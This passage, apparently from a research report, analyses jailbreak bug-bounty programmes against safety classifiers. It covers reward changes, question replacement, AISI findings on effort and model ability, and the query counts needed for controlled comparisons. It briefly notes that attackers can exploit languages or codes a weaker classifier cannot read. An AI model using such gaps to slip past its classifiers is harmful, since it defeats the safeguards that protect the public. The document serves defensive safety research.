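Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend regular human red teaming alongside synthetic tests. They warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to a limited set of cases. Stored tests are still much better for small comparisons, and the team based most of its own design choices on them.

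### Why the results rarely identify a cause

The production system differs from the separate classifiers in what it reads, the models its classifiers are built from and the model it protects. If it is more robust, any of these differences could be the reason. The programme also changed: starting with the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, cut rewards for strategies that worked on fewer questions, and gave attackers sample questions with the lists used for grading. Higher rewards and better information should have helped the attackers, which would make the later systems look less robust than they are. Smaller rewards for partial success could have had the opposite effect by discouraging people from reporting strategies that worked on only six or seven questions.

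They also replaced four of the eight questions. In the prototype's bounty, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. Replacing a few easy questions with hard ones could therefore reduce the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found, even if the classifier stayed the same.

Attacks also become more sophisticated as defences improve, according to Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*, whose team has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks. A classifier released in 2026 therefore faces attackers who have learned from earlier systems. If it takes them as long to break as an older classifier took in 2024, it is probably stronger, but nobody can say by how much.

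AISI's comparisons between companies raise similar difficulties. Its researchers think the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. Their judgement is reasonable, since they have seen many systems, but "effort" covers more training data, more red teaming, larger classifiers and faster repairs, and AISI does not separate them.

AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack in a public competition, with differences in ability accounting for only about 10% of the variation. This result is about the attacked models rather than their classifiers, so it does not contradict Anthropic's finding that larger classifiers do better on stored attacks. It suggests that upgrading the guarded model does not remove the need to improve its classifier. An upgrade could help an attacker, because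 a more capable model may understand a language or code that a weaker classifier cannot read.

One of AISI's comparisons comes closer to a controlled experiment because it uses a single model. Experts needed much more time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. The model's general ability is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the subject or from the defences the company built for it. AISI attributes it to both, since companies add classifiers specifically for biology, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying customers.

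A programme could isolate the effect of one factor, such as classifier size, by randomly assigning attackers to two classifiers that differ only in that factor and have the same refusal rate, questions and rewards. The obstacle is the number of queries required. If the smaller classifier had the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities as Anthropic's separate classifiers, and the larger one had half that rate, researchers would need to find about 70 such vulnerabilities in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That would take roughly 2.5 million queries against each classifier, compared with about 1.7 million in all four of Anthropic's campaigns combined.
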